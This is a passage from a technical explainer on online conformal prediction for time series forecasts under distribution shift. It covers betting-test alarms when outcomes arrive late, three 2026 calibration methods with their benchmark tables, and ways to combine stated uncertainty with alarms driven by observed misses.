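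The operator must also choose each bet before seeing its outcome, and whether an outcome is recorded must not depend on whether it was a miss. The test raises no alarm if dead batteries hide the worst misses, and it raises false alarms if technicians retrieve readings only after complaints, because misses are then overrepresented.

Long horizons violate the first condition. If forecasts again reach an hour ahead, one gust can make six overlapping forecasts miss, and a single test would multiply its evidence by 4⁶ = 4,096. A safe remedy is to run six tests, each using every sixth forecast, and raise the threshold for each from 20 to 120, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. An alarm then requires at least four misses in the same test, so if the first affected forecast goes out at 14:00, the earliest alarm comes at 18:00.

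With the slow radio link, 18 forecasts are pending at any time, so the operator needs 18 tests with a threshold of 360. An alarm then requires five misses spaced three hours apart. The forecast behind the fifth miss goes out at 02:00, and its outcome arrives at 05:00, 15 hours after the first affected forecast.

Delayed outcomes can also push the adaptive level below −γ, the lower bound proved for immediate outcomes. With the slow link, 20 forecasts go out with finite intervals before the third miss arrives and makes the level negative. If all 20 miss, the level falls from 0.1 to −0.8. Intervals then stay infinite for more than a day, even if the forecaster recovers within an hour.

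### Correcting the forecast as well as the interval

The methods so far leave the point forecast as it is. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, also correct it. They freeze a trained forecaster and add a small correction layer,

corrected forecast = z + s × (zW + b),

where z is the original forecast, W and b are learned, and the gate s lies between 0 and 1. If s is near zero, the original forecast passes through almost unchanged.

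The correction's parameters, W and b, have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Before each forecast, the method draws five versions of the correction and compares how much their forecasts disagree on recent inputs with how much they disagree on training inputs. The difference is a mismatch signal that can be computed without outcomes. The method combines this signal with the error on stored training examples and a penalty for complexity to form a "certificate". When the outcome arrives, the method updates the correction to reduce both the certificate and the latest forecast error.

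The theory behind the certificate includes another term for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, but Huang and colleagues leave it out of the online calculation because it requires outcomes that are not yet available. Like a Gaussian process's variance, the mismatch signal therefore need not rise when a concept shift begins.

The experiments tested the method on electricity transformers, training on one station and testing on another, and on influenza-like illness, training on data up to 2020 and testing on 2021 to 2026. The table gives mean absolute errors for 24-step forecasts. TCN is a convolutional network, and GPT4TS is an adapted language model.

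| Forecaster and test | No correction | Correction never updated | Updated, no certificate | Full method | Full method without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, other transformer | 2.51 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT4TS, other transformer | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| TCN, illness after 2020 | 4.54 | 4.46 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 0.99 |
| GPT4TS, illness after 2020 | 1.32 | 1.87 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 0.97 |

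Learning from outcomes accounts for most of the improvement. The certificate helped TCN noticeably on data from the other transformer but hardly at all on the illness data, which Huang and colleagues chose to illustrate concept shift. The gate made results worse on the illness data, probably because it held back needed corrections. The main results also assume that outcomes arrive one step late, which favours a method that relies so heavily on them.

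Huang and colleagues suggest also using the certificate for monitoring. When a model trained on Miami weather was run on a stream from New York, the certificate rose when the mismatch was stronger and responded to local jumps in error. They present it as a signal, not as a bound on the actual forecast error. An operator would still need a threshold to use it as an alarm, and a plot of one stream doesn't show how many false alarms that threshold would produce.

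### Learning to predict the error

In *Online Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting via Uncertainty-Driven Dual-Expert Calibration*, Wen, Chen and Feng (2026) use past errors to warn in advance that a forecast may be unreliable. Their method, Under-Cali, handles series with irregular and missing observations. A small network takes the recent inputs and the forecast and predicts how large the squared error will be, as a score between 0 and 1 relative to the smallest and largest errors so far. Forecasts with low scores go to a "reliable" correction module and those with high scores go to an "unreliable" one, so that learning from unusual inputs doesn't worsen the corrections for ordinary ones.

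The method sends a forecast to the unreliable module if its score is at least a quarter of a standard deviation above the running mean. The modules learn from a batch of forecasts only if the batch's average score exceeds another running mean by three quarters of a standard deviation.

These thresholds follow recent scores, so scores that stay high eventually stop exceeding them. Suppose scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.08, then rise permanently to 0.4. The second running mean moves a quarter of the way toward the new value with each batch. The first five batches exceed the threshold, but the sixth doesn't, even if the forecasts haven't improved. This is reasonable for deciding when the model should learn, but the lack of an alarm doesn't tell an operator that the forecasts have recovered.

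Wen and colleagues combined Under-Cali with 21 forecasters on four datasets, and the squared error fell in 79 of the 84 combinations. On human movement data, where the shift was strong, the error fell by 22% for one forecaster and by less than 1% for another. The largest failure was on hospital data, where one forecaster's error rose from 0.77 to 0.95.

Comparisons with simpler versions, using a single forecaster, suggest that the predicted score contributes only a little of this. On the movement data, the error was 0.138 with no adaptation, 0.129 with a single module that learned from every batch, and 0.126 with the full method. Assigning forecasts to the two modules at random gave 0.127. In an example on the same data, the predicted scores followed the actual errors well but were slightly too low. Wen and colleagues report forecast errors but not interval coverage, so the results don't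 show whether a user could rely on the score as a warning. To avoid learning from noise, the network updates only on low-score forecasts, so it trains least on the inputs that matter most for a warning.

### Weighting past errors by similarity

*RareCP* (Heurich, Granz and Landgraf, 2026) builds each interval from the errors made in the past situations most similar to the present one, whereas plain conformal prediction treats all past errors alike, whether they come from a calm night or a storm. Several small networks each learn a different measure of similarity, and a gate combines their results. The errors keep their signs, so if forecasts on clear nights have usually been too warm, the interval extends further on the cold side. The adaptive level of Gibbs and Candès then adjusts the width according to whether each new observation falls inside the interval.

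Tests of the method used one-step forecasts with 80% intervals. The table shows results for the pretrained forecaster TiRex. The interval score combines interval width with a penalty for misses, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Score, 10 datasets | Coverage | Score, 22 datasets | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent errors, equal weights | 0.72 | 79% | 1.09 | 77% |
| The same with an adaptive level | 0.69 | 80% | 1.06 | 80% |
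| RareCP | 0.61 | 80% | 1.01 | 75% |
| TiRex's own quantiles | 0.59 | 80% | 0.83 | 80% |

On the ten datasets used to tune it, RareCP has the same average coverage as the adaptive level alone but distributes interval width better. On the larger collection, its coverage falls to 75%. Heurich and colleagues suggest that sparse or abrupt drift remains difficult, which is plausible because the method always retrieves a set number of past situations, even if none resembles the present. The adaptive level contributed only about one percentage point of the 23.6% improvement over equal weights, so most of the gain comes from the similarity search.

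TiRex's own quantiles did better than all three corrections, by a wide margin on the larger collection. When a forecaster's uncertainty estimates are already good, replacing them with intervals built only from past errors can discard useful information. The corrections help more with a forecaster like ARIMA, where RareCP lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.68 on the ten datasets.

Weighting past errors by similarity may also help less than it seems to. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) gave more weight to past errors made when the series was oscillating in a similar way, and found that on real series this had much the same effect as favoring recent errors. Methods that respond directly to misses came closest to the target coverage.

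### Delay, false alarms and the shifts each signal catches

An advance warning comes with the forecast, whereas the betting tests above need at least four hours to raise an alarm for hour-ahead forecasts, and 15 with the slow radio link. That delay is too long for a fruit grower who has to light heaters tonight, but it may be short enough for a technician deciding whether to retrain the forecaster.

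The two signals also differ in their false alarms. If the operator sets a threshold on σ that flags 5% of ordinary forecasts, station 7 produces about seven flags a day, and that share isn't guaranteed to hold in other weather. A betting test does offer a guarantee on false alarms. With a 40% miss rate and outcomes that arrive immediately, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about seven forecasts.

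The adaptive level makes a poor alarm by comparison. Even when the intervals are correct at every level and the misses are independent, with a step size of 0.05 the level falls below zero and the interval becomes infinite about once in 370 forecasts, or every two and a half days at station 7. With a step size of 0.005, an infinite interval is a much more reliable sign of trouble, but it takes 23 straight misses to get one from a level of 0.1.

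| Change | Stated uncertainty (σ) | Alarm from observed misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stations fall silent | Often rises at once, sometimes too little | Works only where outcomes still arrive |
| Unfamiliar inputs, larger errors | May rise with the first forecast, often too little | Comes after several misses |
| Unfamiliar inputs, forecasts still good | May rise needlessly | Stays quiet, apart from chance |
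| Gusty weather, with σ correctly larger | Rises, as it should | Stays quiet, because coverage holds |
| The meadow floods (concept shift) | Gives no warning of the first miss | Comes after several misses |
| Miss rate creeps from 10% to 20% | May not react | Comes late, and only if the bet suits a small change |

In the first row, a quiet error-based alarm is no evidence that the forecasts are good, because silent stations record few outcomes.

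### Using both signals

The simplest combination is to record standardized errors, |y − μ| / σ, instead of plain ones. The interval becomes μ ± Qσ, where Q comes from the recorded errors and the adaptive level. If Q is 1.6 when stations fail and σ rises from 1 °C to 3 °C, the interval immediately widens from ±1.6 °C to ±4.8 °C. If the meadow floods and σ doesn't move, the misses lower the adaptive level, which raises Q. Gibbs and Candès did something similar in their stock test, dividing each error by the predicted volatility.

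Scaling errors by σ works only if σ tends to rise with the errors. On the cell-nuclei images from a new hospital, σ apparently fell while the errors grew, so scaling would have made the first intervals narrower than fixed-width ones. Before relying on scaled errors, the operator should check whether they varied less than unscaled errors on past shifts.

A betting test can also use σ, because the operator may base each bet on anything known before the outcome. When σ is unusually high for the conditions, the operator might bet on a miss rate of 70% instead of 40%. A miss then multiplies the evidence by 7 and a hit multiplies it by 1/3. The bet is still fair if the intervals are correct, so the 5% limit on false alarms holds. Two misses at the start bring the evidence to 49 and raise the alarm, whereas the ordinary bet needs three misses. If σ rose but the intervals are still correct, the hits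 that follow quickly reduce the evidence.

After an alarm, the operator can also have the forecaster discard its old data. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) builds a drift detector into the conformal method. Restarting the error record makes the new intervals relevant sooner, but they are based on few errors at first, so a false alarm also does harm.

An operator can also use a jump in σ to identify where outcomes need to arrive faster. On the north slope, a portable sensor with a fast link would allow the earliest error-based alarm after four hours instead of 15.
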